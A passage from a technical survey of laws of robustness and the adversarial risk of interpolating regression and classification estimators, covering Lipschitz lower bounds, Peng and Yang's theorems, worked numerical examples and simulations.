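Bubeck and Sellke assume that the model has p adjustable parameters, each at most polynomially large in n and d, and that its output changes in a controlled way when the parameters change. The inputs must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, or from a mixture of a limited number of such distributions. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant L deviates from its mean by more than t with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. The uniform distribution on a sphere satisfies it. Labels lie between −1 and 1. With high probability, every function in the class with training error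 at most σ² − ε then has a Lipschitz constant of at least order

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors.

The proof is simplest for random labels of ±1. Because of isoperimetry, a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others. At least one of the two values has probability at most about exp(−d/L²), so the function fits all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about exp(p) distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L².

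The bound is nearly tight in high dimension. If n is at most polynomial in d, n random points on a sphere are all at least a constant distance apart, and a sum of n wide bumps can interpolate them with a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. The sum has n(d+1) parameters, with d for each bump's centre and one for its height.

In fixed dimension the bound adds little. A kernel interpolant needs about n(d+1) parameters, so √(nd/p) is close to 1, whereas the closest pair of points forces slopes of order σ·n^(2/d). Using a smaller model does not raise the bound much, because fitting n random labels takes roughly n parameters, which keeps the bound near √d, ignoring logarithms. The sharpest version of the theorem also requires d to be at least a constant times L²σ²/ε², which fails for fixed d as L grows.

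Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks with unbounded weights can violate their law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks, up to one logarithmic factor, even when the weights are unbounded. With m hidden units, its bound is of order √(n/m), which is again about constant once m is comparable to n.

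Das and colleagues replace the squared error with a wider family of losses in *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence* (2024). *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that this family covers common classification losses. Das and colleagues' probability bound depends on nd/L² and on the size of the function class in the same way as Bubeck and Sellke's, so it is equally uninformative about fixed d. They also repeat the remark that no similar law holds for the average squared gradient, and leave open how to treat local versions of the Lipschitz constant.

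Only *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant that grows with n in fixed dimension, regardless of the number of parameters. The inputs can have any distribution on the unit ball, and the labels and function values lie between −1 and 1. For d ≥ 3, with high probability, every function with training error at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least order ε·n^(1/d).

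The proof compares squared error on the training data with expected squared error on new data. Every function has an expected error of at least σ² on new data, so a training error of σ² − ε means a gap of at least ε. For functions with Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible gap is of order L·n^(−1/d), because n points leave holes about n^(−1/d) wide in the ball. So L must be at least of order ε·n^(1/d).

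This exponent is half the one at the closest pair because the theorem also covers functions that do not interpolate. A fit can ignore the few points with unusually close neighbours and still keep its training error well below σ² with slopes of order n^(1/d). Wu and colleagues show that even exact interpolation can achieve n^(1/d) if the points are at least n^(−1/d) apart, but random points are not spread that evenly. The theorem also does not separate benign fits from harmful ones, so the volume argument is needed for that.

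The constants in the bound are also very loose. For d = 3, a million points, ε = 0.25 and 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant is at least 0.014, and this lower bound doesn't reach 1 until there are about 3·10¹¹ points.

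## What small input changes do to an interpolator

Peng and Yang, and Hou and colleagues, measure the harm from small input changes directly, as an expected error. This error reflects how many inputs lie close to a steep place and how wrong the prediction becomes there, which the Lipschitz constant does not measure.

### Adversarial risk

Suppose an adversary can move a test input x to any point x′ within distance r before the estimator makes its prediction. The adversarial risk at perturbation radius r is

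R_r(f̂, f*) = E[ sup (f̂(x′) − f*(x))² ],

where the supremum, or largest value, runs over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. As with average risk, the expectation runs over the training data and the test input. At r = 0 the adversary cannot move anything and the two risks are equal. A larger r gives the adversary more choice, so adversarial risk can only rise with r.

The formula compares the prediction at x′ with the true value at the original input x. This suits cases such as a forged sensor reading, where the estimator's input changes but the right answer does not. Even a perfect estimator can therefore have a positive adversarial risk. If f*(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1 and r = 0.1, the adversary can always move the input by 0.1, so f* has an adversarial risk of 0.01.

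The adversary in this definition knows the fitted function and the true value, chooses a new perturbation for each test input and has unlimited computing time, but it does not change the training data. Peng and Yang also consider other limits on the perturbation, such as letting the adversary move every coordinate by up to r. For fixed d, these alternatives change the results only by constant factors.

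Changing an estimator at one point leaves its average risk the same, but the change affects the supremum for every input within distance r, because an adversary can move any of those inputs to that point.

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that a supremum over infinitely many points may not be measurable, in which case its expectation is undefined, and gives conditions that rule this out. The problem does not arise for an estimator that is continuous except at the n training points.

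A small Lipschitz constant L guarantees robustness. Moving the input by r changes the prediction by at most Lr, so the adversarial risk is at most 2L²r² plus twice the average risk. A large L does not necessarily mean poor robustness, since the steep part may affect very few inputs. For this reason, Peng and Yang describe the Lipschitz constant in the laws of robustness as a proxy.

### A thousand noisy points on a line

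Suppose that n = 1,000 training inputs are uniformly random on the interval from 0 to 1, f* is zero everywhere, and the label noise is standard normal. The estimator is zero except for a triangular spike at each training point, which rises to the label and falls back to zero within 10⁻⁶ on either side. On average, one pair of points lies closer together than 10⁻⁶ and needs narrower spikes. The smooth part of this idealised spiky-smooth interpolator equals f* exactly, so all the error comes from the spikes.

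A triangular spike of height h and half-width w adds 2wh²/3 to the average risk. The mean of h² is 1 and w is 10⁻⁶, so the thousand spikes add 1,000 · 2 · 10⁻⁶/3, or about 0.0007.

An adversary who can move a test input by up to r = 10⁻⁴ can reach any training point in an interval of length 0.0002 centered on that input. The probability that none of the thousand training points lies in this interval is 0.9998^1000, or about 82%, so the adversary can move about 18% of test inputs onto a training point. With r = 10⁻³, the share is about 86%.

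At each of these inputs, the adversary moves to the training point with the largest noise, and the squared error equals the square of that noise. With r = 10⁻⁴, about 16.4% of inputs have exactly one training point within reach, where the squared noise averages 1. Another 1.6% have two, and the larger squared noise averages 1.64. Including the rare cases of three or more, the adversarial risk is about 0.19, almost 300 times the average risk. With r = 10⁻³, an input has two training points within reach on average, and the adversarial risk is about 1.47, which exceeds the noise variance because the adversary can often choose the worst of several labels.

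If we make the spikes a thousand times narrower, the slope next to a label of size 1 rises from a million to a billion, and the risks change as follows:

| Radius r | Inputs that can reach a training point | Adversarial risk, half-width 10⁻⁶ | Adversarial risk, half-width 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average risk) | 0% | 0.0007 | 0.0000007 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.02% | 0.0009 | 0.0002 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.2% | 0.0027 | 0.0020 |
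| 10⁻⁵ | 2% | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 18% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 10⁻³ | 86% | 1.47 | 1.47 |

The average risk falls by a factor of a thousand. The adversarial risk at r = 10⁻⁴ falls by less than 0.001. As long as few inputs can reach two training points at once, the adversarial risk is about

n · (2r + 2w/3).

The half-width w appears only in the second term, which hardly matters once r is well above w. The damage then depends on how many noisy points lie within reach and how large their noise is, and no longer on the slope of the spikes.

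The Lipschitz bound is useless here. The largest of 1,000 standard normal labels is about 3.4 in absolute value, so the wider spikes have a Lipschitz constant of at least 3.4 million. At r = 10⁻⁴ the bound 2L²r² is more than 200,000, while the adversarial risk is 0.19. If a single label had noise of size 1 and all the others were exact, the estimator would still have a slope of a million, but its adversarial risk at this radius would be only 0.0002.

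In practice the smooth part also has some error. If it averages the nearest 100 labels, its average risk is about 0.01. Without spikes, its adversarial risk at r = 10⁻³ is also about 0.01, because moving the window by 10⁻³ changes only about one label at each end. The jump to 1.47 therefore comes from fitting the labels exactly.

### Aimed and random perturbations

If x instead moves to a random point within 10⁻⁴, the new input is still almost uniformly distributed, so the expected squared error stays at about 0.0007. Peng and Yang mention inputs measured with error as another setting for their theory. For an estimator with narrow spikes, though, ordinary measurement error is nearly harmless, and only an error aimed at a training point does much damage.

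An adversary who has the training data knows where the spikes are, but one who can only query the fitted function has to search for them. Suppose one spike lies within reach and the perturbation radius is r = 10⁻⁴. In one dimension, a random guess lands on the spike about 1% of the time if its half-width w is 10⁻⁶, and about 0.001% of the time if w is 10⁻⁹. In d dimensions the chance is (w/r)^d for round spikes, which falls exponentially with d. Narrower spikes are therefore harder to find, but adversarial risk does not take this difficulty into account.

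### A lower bound for every interpolator

The triangular spikes are not to blame for the result. Peng and Yang prove a lower bound, their Theorem 1, for every exact interpolator and for every estimator that stays within a tolerance δ of each label. They assume that the inputs have a density between two positive constants on the unit cube, that the noise is Gaussian and that f* has Hölder smoothness s*. They then consider the largest adversarial risk that an estimator can have over all such f*. For every estimator within the tolerance, this worst-case risk is at least a constant times

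r^(2·min(1, s*)) + n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)) + ∫ E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ] dx.

Here ξᵢ is the noise in the i-th label, and the maximum is over the training points within r of x. If there are none, the maximum is zero. The subscript plus means that negative values count as zero.

The first two terms apply to all estimators. The first arises because f* itself can change by an amount of order r^min(1, s*) within a distance r. The second is the minimax rate for unperturbed inputs. Only the third term comes from fitting the labels. When δ = 0, it is the average over x of the largest squared noise within distance r of x, which we calculated earlier for the thousand points on a line.

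The proof of the third term takes four steps:

1. The function f* = 0 belongs to the class, so the worst-case risk is at least the risk for this function. Its labels are pure noise, yᵢ = ξᵢ.
2. An interpolator equals ξᵢ at each training point. An estimator within δ of the label has an absolute value of at least |ξᵢ| − δ there.
3. If a training point lies within r of x, the adversary can move x to that point. The supremum is therefore at least the largest squared prediction among the training points within reach.
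4. Averaging over x and the noise gives the integral, multiplied by the lower limit on the density of the inputs.

If a quantity is at least as large as each of three terms, it is at least a third of their sum, so the three lower bounds combine into one.

These steps don't assume a kernel, a norm, a training method or even continuity. Even an estimator designed for a known radius r and using f* itself must equal yᵢ at xᵢ, and the adversary can still move the input there. The Gaussian assumption is used only for the other two terms and the later estimates of the integral's size.

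For uniform inputs on the unit interval, the constant in step 4 is 1. So every interpolator in the example, whether it is a Laplace interpolant, a nearest-neighbour rule or a deep network, has an adversarial risk of at least 0.193 at r = 10⁻⁴. The risk of the estimator with spikes of half-width 10⁻⁹ is less than one millionth above this bound.

Peng and Yang point out that the inconsistency theorems for smooth kernels also imply a bad adversarial risk. But those theorems don't rule out that a better kernel or network architecture could avoid the problem, as spiky-smooth kernels do for average risk. A bound that uses only the values at the training points applies to every architecture, so a new one cannot help as long as the network fits the noisy labels.

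At r = 0, almost no x coincides with a training point, so the third term is zero and the bound becomes the ordinary minimax rate. The theorem therefore does not contradict the consistency results for singular weights and spiky-smooth kernels.

### An interpolator that attains the bound

Peng and Yang's Theorem 2 gives a matching upper bound for noise whose tails are no heavier than Gaussian, so the lower bound is tight for such noise. They use the construction described earlier, which takes a good estimator, moves its prediction to within δ of the label at each training point, and leaves it unchanged farther than τ from the data.

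The starting estimator must satisfy a stricter requirement than a small average risk. For every x, its expected largest squared error within distance r of x must be at most a constant times r^(2s*) + n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)). An estimator that already has spikes fails this requirement, because its largest error is large in any ball that contains a spike. A piecewise polynomial fit from Peng and Yang's earlier work satisfies the requirement.

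The adversarial risk of the changed estimator is then at most a constant times

(r + τ)^(2·min(1, s*)) + n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)) + ∫ E[ max (|ξᵢ| − δ)₊² ] dx,

where the maximum now runs over the training points within r + τ of x. To see why, follow an adversary who moves x to x′. The error at x′ has three parts:

- The true function may differ between x and x′, by an amount of order r^min(1, s*).
- The starting estimator has an error at x′, which the requirement above controls.
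- The change near the data adds a correction, but only if x′ lies within τ of some training point. That point is then within r + τ of x. The correction is no larger than the biggest gap there between a label and the starting estimator, less the tolerance δ, and this gap consists of the noise and the starting estimator's own error.

If τ = 0, the upper and lower bounds have the same three terms. An estimator changed only at the n training points is therefore as robust as an interpolator can be, up to a constant factor. This estimator is discontinuous, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. Peng and Yang present it as a theoretical tool and do not recommend it for practical use.

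Continuous and differentiable interpolators can also attain the bound if τ stays within the same limit that keeps their average risk at the optimal rate. With d = 2, s* = 2 and n = 10,000, τ can be of order n^(−5/6), or about 0.0005.

Theorem 2 does not directly cover the spiky-smooth kernel, because the kernel's smooth part would have to meet the requirement on the largest error in each ball. But the kernel's spikes are far narrower than this limit on τ allows. Their extra steepness adds almost nothing to adversarial risk at any radius above the spike width, since fitting the label already gives the adversary everything the steepness would.

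### Targets other than zero

Although a minimax bound concerns the worst f* in a class, the proof uses the easiest function to predict, f* = 0. Someone who guessed this in advance could ignore the data, always predict 0, and make no error, however an adversary changed the input.

Any other f* gives the adversary at least as much room. If a training point xᵢ lies within r of x, then at xᵢ an exact interpolator differs from f*(x) by

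ξᵢ + f*(xᵢ) − f*(x).

Given the inputs, the difference f*(xᵢ) − f*(x) is a fixed shift. Adding a fixed shift to a mean-zero Gaussian variable makes it less likely to fall between −t and t, for any t. The largest error within distance r of x is therefore, on average, at least as large as it would be for f* = 0. With independent Gaussian noise, the integral lower bound holds for each individual f*, averaged over the density of the inputs. If the noise is skewed, a shift may reduce the error, but by no more than f* changes within distance r.

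Hou and colleagues prove a similar result in a different way, for any f* bounded in absolute value by a constant C. Among the inputs the adversary can reach from x, the highest prediction is at least the largest noise term minus C, and the lowest is at most the smallest noise term plus C. The adversary can choose either one. Since f*(x) is a single number, at least one of the two predictions is off by at least half the gap between them.

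For example, suppose 20 training points lie within reach, the noise is standard normal and f* stays between −1 and 1. The largest and smallest noise values are about 3.7 apart on average, so the two predictions differ by at least 1.7 on average and the adversary can cause an error of about 0.9. This estimate is cruder than the shift argument's, which is about twice as large. But the gap between the extremes keeps growing as more points come within reach, while C stays the same, so the adversarial risk grows without limit if the expected number of points within reach also grows without limit.

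The theorem is stated for the minimum-norm interpolant of the neural tangent kernel, but its proof uses only the fact that the estimator passes through the labels, so the conclusion holds for any interpolator.

### Less steep interpolators

A smoother interpolator, without such sharp spikes, cannot resist small input changes much better, because the lower bound applies to smooth and rough interpolators alike. In the example with a thousand points, a smoother interpolator is worse.

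In one dimension, the interpolator with the smallest Lipschitz constant joins neighbouring labels with straight lines. Its steepest slope occurs near the closest pair of points and is of order a million, about a thousand times less than the slope of the spikes with half-width 10⁻⁹. But its average risk is about two thirds of the noise variance, by the earlier calculation for random forests. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 0.67 at every radius, while the spikes have an adversarial risk of 0.19 at r = 10⁻⁴.

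Moderately widening the spikes also makes the estimate worse. If the triangular spikes have a half-width of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁹, the average risk rises to roughly 0.07, and the adversarial risk at r = 10⁻⁴ rises from 0.19 to roughly 0.25. A gentler slope leaves the estimate wrong over a longer stretch, so more test inputs lie close to a point where it is wrong. Gentler slopes help only if r is too small for the adversary to move an input far up a spike, and even then the average risk is higher.

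An interpolator can still be robust if few test inputs have a noisy training point within reach. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) gives an example from classification, with inputs distributed uniformly on a sphere in d dimensions and n = 1.01^d samples. For any adversarial radius below 1/4 and any rate of label noise below 1, there is, with high probability, a classifier that fits every label and has adversarial risk close to zero when d is large. The training points are so far apart that almost no test input lies within 1/4 of one. If d is fixed instead, even a small radius eventually reaches many training points as n grows.

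## How the cost depends on radius, sample size, dimension and closeness of fit

The lower bound for interpolators has three terms. Two apply to every estimator, and the third comes from fitting the labels. Whether the third term matters depends on how large the other two are.

### The best rate without interpolation

Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, found the smallest worst-case adversarial risk that any estimator can have, interpolating or not, when f* has Hölder smoothness s*. It is of order

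r^(2·min(1, s*)) + n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)).

These are the first two terms of the lower bound for interpolators. No estimator avoids the term in r, because an estimator close to f* changes about as much as f* does, and a much flatter one is far from f*. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, had already found the same kind of sum for the largest error over all inputs, and Hou and colleagues prove the two-term rate for Sobolev classes.

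The estimator that attains the rate divides the input space into cells. For each cell, it fits one polynomial to the training points within a distance h of the cell's centre and uses that polynomial throughout the cell. The window h is of order n^(−1/(2s*+d)), as in ordinary regression, or of order r if r is larger. Using a single polynomial per cell rules out isolated bad points. Peng and Yang describe an estimator that has such points. It is wrong at eⁿ evenly spaced points on a line, and its adversarial risk does not converge even at r = e^(−n).

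A user rarely knows s* or r, so a second version of the estimator works without them. It tries many windows at each input and keeps the widest one whose fit agrees, within the noise, with the fits from all narrower windows. This replaces n with n/log n in the rate. Peng and Yang leave open whether the logarithm is avoidable.

For small r the adversary makes no difference to the order of the risk. Setting the two terms equal gives the radius at which this changes:

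r = n^(−max(1, s*)/(2s*+d)).

With d = 2, s* = 2 and n = 10,000, this radius is n^(−1/3), or about 0.046. The later paper on interpolation gives min(1, s*) instead of max(1, s*) where it describes this threshold. That would put the threshold at 0.22, where r² is more than 20 times the minimax rate of 0.0022. A condition elsewhere in the same paper has the correct exponent, as does the 2025 paper.

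The threshold is largest at s* = 1. In the same example it is 0.1 there and 0.046 at both s* = 0.5 and s* = 2. Rough functions can change a lot within a short distance. Smooth functions change less, but an estimator can learn them so accurately that even a small change dominates its error.

### The interpolation term at small and large radii

For Gaussian label noise with level σ, Theorem 5 of Peng and Yang gives the size of the extra term for estimators that fit every label to within δ, where δ is at most a fixed fraction of σ. The size depends on n·r^d, which is, up to a constant, the expected number of training points that the adversary can reach from a test input.

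- When n·r^d goes to zero, the term is of order n·r^d. Only a small share of inputs have a training point within reach, and each of them costs about σ² on average.
- When n·r^d is at least a constant, so that r is of the order of the spacing n^(−1/d) or larger, the term is at least a constant and the adversarial risk no longer converges to zero.
- When n·r^d is larger than a certain multiple of log n, the term is of order log(n·r^d). The adversary can choose among many noisy labels, and the largest of k squared Gaussian errors is roughly 2σ²·ln k.

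The log n condition ensures that every ball of radius r contains about as many training points as expected. For exact interpolation, Hou and colleagues prove a lower bound of order log(n·r^d) under the weaker condition that n·r^d goes to infinity.

The table below compares the terms for d = 2, s* = 2, n = 10,000, uniform inputs on the unit square and σ = 1. The third column omits constants. The last column is the integral from the lower bound at δ = 0, without edge effects.

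| r | Average number of training points within reach | r² + n^(−2/3) | Interpolation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0003 | 0.0022 | 0.0003 |
| 0.0005 | 0.008 | 0.0022 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.0022 | 0.03 |
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.0023 | 2.0 |
| 0.05 | 79 | 0.0047 | 7.3 |

Interpolators lose the ordinary minimax rate once n·r^d exceeds n^(−2s*/(2s*+d)), that is, once r exceeds

n^(−(4s*+d)/(d(2s*+d))).

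Here this radius is n^(−5/6), or about 0.0005. (In the table, the interpolation term is already larger at that radius because a disc has area πr² and the formula drops the π.) An ordinary estimator keeps its rate up to a radius about a hundred times larger. The earlier limit on the width τ within which an interpolator may depart from a good estimator has the same exponent. In both cases, n balls of the given radius must have a total volume no larger than the minimax rate.

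When the radius equals the spacing, 0.01, the interpolator's risk is already about a thousand times the rate of an ordinary estimator. It is also higher than the risk of ignoring the data and always predicting zero. If f* lies between −1 and 1, the zero estimator has an adversarial risk of at most 1 at every radius, while every exact interpolator has at least about 2.0 at r = 0.01. Peng and Yang make this comparison for large n, where the interpolator's risk grows without limit and the zero estimator's stays bounded.

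The interpolation term is proportional to σ², so it shrinks as the labels become more accurate. With σ = 0.05 instead of 1, the entry at r = 0.01 falls from 2.0 to 0.005, about twice the ordinary rate. The thresholds in the theorems don't show this because σ is held constant there.

### Why more data can hurt

Additional data cannot worsen the optimal rate for estimators in general. If r is fixed, the term in n shrinks and the term in r stays where it is. The interpolation term goes the other way, because every new training point is another noisy label that the adversary can move an input onto. At a fixed radius of 0.01, with the rest of the example unchanged:

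| n | Average number within reach | r² + n^(−2/3) | Interpolation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 0.0023 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 31 | 0.0006 | 5.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 314 | 0.0002 | 9.8 |

Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In their example, they fix r at (n/log n)^(−1/d) and raise the sample size from n to n^η for some η > 1. The adversarial risk of the best interpolator then rises from order log log n to order log n.

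A user with a million points could therefore make an interpolator much more robust by fitting a random thousand of them and discarding the rest. The interpolation term would fall from 9.8 to 0.30, while the ordinary error would rise from about 0.0002 to 0.01. Averaging the labels instead of fitting them would use all the data and avoid both the interpolation term and the rise in ordinary error.

### Why higher dimension helps

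In high dimension the training points lie farther apart, so an adversary with a given radius reaches fewer of them. For a million uniform points in the unit cube:

| d | Spacing n^(−1/d) | Average number within reach if each coordinate may move by 0.1 | Minimax rate for s* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 40,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| 100 | 0.87 | practically 0 | 0.59 |

With a hundred coordinates, the adversary would need to be able to move each one by about 0.44, nearly half its range, to have one training point within reach on average. The lower bound that Wu and colleagues proved on the Lipschitz constant also weakens as the dimension grows. It scales as n^(1/d), which for a million points is 1,000 in two dimensions, 4 in ten and 1.1 in a hundred.

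As r grows in up to four dimensions, the interpolation term always exceeds the minimax rate before the term in r does. From five dimensions on, the term in r exceeds it first if f* is smooth enough, namely if s* is greater than d/(d − 4). For example, with d = 10, s* = 2 and n = 10,000, the r² term exceeds the minimax rate at r = 0.27, and the interpolation term n·r¹⁰ exceeds r² only at r = n^(−1/8), or 0.32. Up to that radius, fitting every noisy label does not change the order of the adversarial risk. In two dimensions, fitting the labels visibly increased the adversarial risk at a radius of 0.0005.

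The last column of the table shows the drawback of this protection. Sparse inputs keep noisy labels out of an adversary's reach, but they also make f* hard to learn, and in a hundred dimensions the best possible estimator is hardly better than a guess. The argument also assumes that the inputs fill the cube. If they lie close to a low-dimensional surface, neighbouring points are as close together as they would be in low dimension, and an adversary who moves inputs along the surface can reach them.

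### How closely the fit may follow the labels

So far the fit has been exact or nearly so. If an estimator may miss each label by up to a larger tolerance δ and otherwise follows f*, it needs a correction of only |ξᵢ| − δ at a training point with noise ξᵢ, or none if |ξᵢ| is less than δ.

For Gaussian noise, the mean square of this correction falls quickly as δ grows. The last column below gives the average squared training error that remains if the estimator makes only the corrections it has to make:

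| δ | Mean squared correction per training point | Remaining training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 σ² | 0 |
| σ | 0.15 σ² | 0.52 σ² |
| 2σ | 0.012 σ² | 0.92 σ² |
| 3σ | 0.0004 σ² | 0.995 σ² |

In the two-dimensional example at r = 0.01, where about three training points are within reach, a tolerance of 2σ adds about 0.035σ² to the adversarial error. With σ = 1, this is still 16 times the minimax rate, while a tolerance of 3σ adds 0.0013σ², which is below that rate.

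The tolerance has to grow with n, because the minimax rate keeps falling and the largest noise among the n labels keeps rising. Peng and Yang's Theorem 3 states that interpolation within δ has no cost in order if

δ ≥ √(C·(2s*/(2s*+d) + γ)·log n),

where n·r^d may be as large as order n^γ and C depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise, the proof works with C = 2σ². In the example, a tolerance slightly above 3.5σ is enough when r is of the order of the spacing, and 5.5σ is enough at every radius.

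A tolerance this large hardly constrains the estimator. The largest of 10,000 Gaussian errors is about 4σ, so with δ = 5.5σ the true function f* almost certainly stays within δ of every label. With δ = 3.5σ, only about five labels in 10,000 lie farther than δ from f*. Peng and Yang call this the low interpolation regime and conclude that "mild interpolation" does not compromise robustness. But in this regime a good estimator's training error is about σ², so it has fitted almost none of the noise.

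Theorem 4 shows that if the tolerance δ grows more slowly than √(log n) and r is at or above the spacing, the adversarial risk cannot fall as fast as any negative power of n, not even n^(−0.01). The theorem assumes that δ is at least a constant and at most a multiple of (log n)^t for some t below 1/2.

The proof of Theorem 4 contains an error that does not affect this conclusion. The formula for the mean squared correction has (δ + σ)² where the integral gives δ² + σ², and the printed lower bound depends on the difference. The correct value is smaller by a factor of order (δ/σ)³. Since δ is at most a power of log n, this weakens the bound by only a power of log n, and the bound still falls more slowly than any power of n.

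Theorem 5 covers tolerances δ up to C₃σ, and its proof takes the constant C₃ below about 0.67. The cost does not change abruptly at that limit. The mean squared correction is positive for every fixed ratio δ/σ, so the cost at the spacing also stays constant in n for a tolerance of σ or 2σ, although the constant is much smaller.

### Simulations in one dimension

Peng and Yang tested six estimators on inputs drawn uniformly between −2 and 2, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.5. The true functions were x³ − x, x + cos(3x) and exp(−x²)·sin(5x), and the training sets had 80, 150 or 300 points. They approximated the adversary by searching a dense grid within r of each of 100 test inputs, and reported the median loss over 100 repetitions.

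A local polynomial fit of degree 7 served as the baseline. Two of the other methods change this fit only at the training points, moving it to within δ of each label. For f*(x) = x³ − x and 80 training points, the losses were:

| Method | Loss at r = 0 | Loss at r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, no interpolation | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, changed to within δ ≈ 0.91 (1.3σ) | 0.072 | 0.203 |
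| Same, changed to within δ = 0.3 (0.4σ) | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial with singular weights, exact fit | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbour, exact fit | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Two-layer ReLU network with the smallest weights that fit exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Without an adversary, the singular-weight fit is nearly as good as the baseline. At adversarial radius r = 0.05, the spacing of 80 points on an interval of length 4, its loss is five times the baseline's. The baseline's loss also doubles, because f* is steep near the ends of the interval. The network's results varied widely between repetitions, with reported standard errors of 0.8 and 2.2, so its medians are less reliable than those of the other methods.

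For x + cos(3x) at r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points lowered the baseline's loss from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the singular-weight fit's loss from 1.233 to 2.246. The singular-weight losses are close to what the lower bound implies. An input has about 4 training points within distance r when n = 80 and about 15 when n = 300, so with noise variance 0.5, the expected largest squared noise among them is about 1.17 and 2.20. Almost all of the singular-weight fit's loss at this radius is therefore unavoidable for any method that fits the labels.

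### A network trained on car data

Peng and Yang used Auto MPG, a data set of 392 cars for predicting fuel consumption in miles per gallon. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units on 300 of the cars for up to 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) and tested it on the other 92. They repeated this for 100 random splits. They scaled the inputs to lie between 0 and 1, and the adversary could change each input by up to r.

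With only weight and horsepower as inputs, the median error on unperturbed test cars rose 14%, from 0.595 at epoch 30 to 0.681 at epoch 1,000. Over the same period, the median adversarial error at r = 0.1 rose from 1.313 to 3.042. The adversarial error reached its minimum slightly earlier in training than the error on unperturbed cars.

Part of the adversarial error has nothing to do with overfitting. A change of 0.1 in weight is a tenth of the range in the data, and a car that much heavier does use more fuel. This part is already present at epoch 30, so the rise in error after that is better evidence that overfitting matters. But training changes more than the fit to the noise, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

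With all the predictors, which Peng and Yang count as d = 7, both errors were lower and the adversarial error grew less as the network fit the labels more closely. This agrees with the theory on dimension. But the extra inputs also add information about fuel consumption, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dimension.

### What the bound implies for neural networks

Peng and Yang apply their theory to neural networks in Corollary 1. If a network satisfies

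(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))² ≤ C₃²σ²/n,

then its worst-case adversarial risk is at least of the order in Theorem 5, whatever its architecture. The proof is one line. Multiplying by n shows that the sum of all squared residuals is at most C₃²σ², so no single residual can exceed C₃σ, and the network belongs to the class that the theorem covers.

This condition is far stricter than requiring a small average training error. With C₃ = 0.67, the squared residuals of all the training points may sum to at most 0.45σ². The average squared residual must therefore be below 0.15% of the noise variance for 300 points and below 0.0045% for 10,000 points. A network that fits 10,000 points closely, with an average squared residual of 1% of σ², still exceeds the limit by a factor of more than 200. Peng and Yang cite a theorem by Kohler and Krzyżak (2021) under which networks trained by gradient descent meet the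 condition.

Part of the conclusion holds under a weaker condition. Suppose f* = 0, so the labels are pure noise, and the average squared residual is εσ². The root mean square of the labels is about σ, and the root mean square distance between the labels and the predictions is √ε·σ. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of the predictions at the training points is at least about (1 − √ε)·σ. As long as few inputs lie within r of two training points, the adversarial risk is then at least about (1 − √ε)² times that of an exact interpolator. For ε = 1% this factor is 0.81, and it does not depend on n. Every network whose average training error is clearly below the noise variance therefore has added adversarial risk of order n·r^d when r is below the spacing between training points.

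The logarithmic growth at larger radii does not carry over to every estimator with a small training error. Consider an estimator that follows f* except at the training points, where it fits each label's noise up to a size of 2σ and ignores any excess. By the table of tolerances, its average squared training error is only 1.2% of σ². Because the fitted noise never exceeds 2σ, its interpolation cost stays below 4σ² at every radius and sample size. The risk can grow without limit only if a network also fits the rare labels with the largest noise, which a small average training error doesn't guarantee.

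## Classifiers that fit flipped labels

In classification, the noise has no rare extreme values, because a label is either right or wrong. Let f*(x), either 0 or 1, be the true class of an input x. Noise flips each training label independently with probability η. An interpolating classifier f matches every training label, including the flipped ones. Its ordinary error is the probability that it predicts the wrong class for a new input.

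### Adversarial risk for a classifier

If an adversary can move a test input by up to r, the adversarial risk of f is

P[ f(x′) ≠ f*(x) for some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r ].

As in regression, the definition compares the prediction at the moved input with the truth at the original one.

Suppose the ball of radius r around x holds probability mass m and contains inputs of one true class. A given training point lands in the ball and has a flipped label with probability ηm. At least one of n training points therefore does so with probability

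1 − (1 − ηm)ⁿ ≈ 1 − exp(−n·η·m).

An interpolating classifier predicts the wrong class at a training point with a flipped label, so the adversary can cause an error by moving x to such a point in the ball. If the ball contains both classes and η is below one half, the probability of an error is at least as high as with one class, because the adversary can also move x to unflipped points of the other class.

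For 10,000 uniform points on the unit square and η = 5%, leaving out edge effects:

| r | Training points within reach | Flipped points within reach | Inputs with at least one flipped point within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.1 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 0.02 | 12.6 | 0.63 | 47% |
| 0.05 | 79 | 3.9 | 98% |

The last column is a lower bound on the adversarial risk of every interpolating classifier. A classifier that equals f* everywhere except at the roughly 500 flipped points has zero ordinary error, and its adversarial risk matches the last column if we ignore points near the boundary between the classes.

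### Differences from regression

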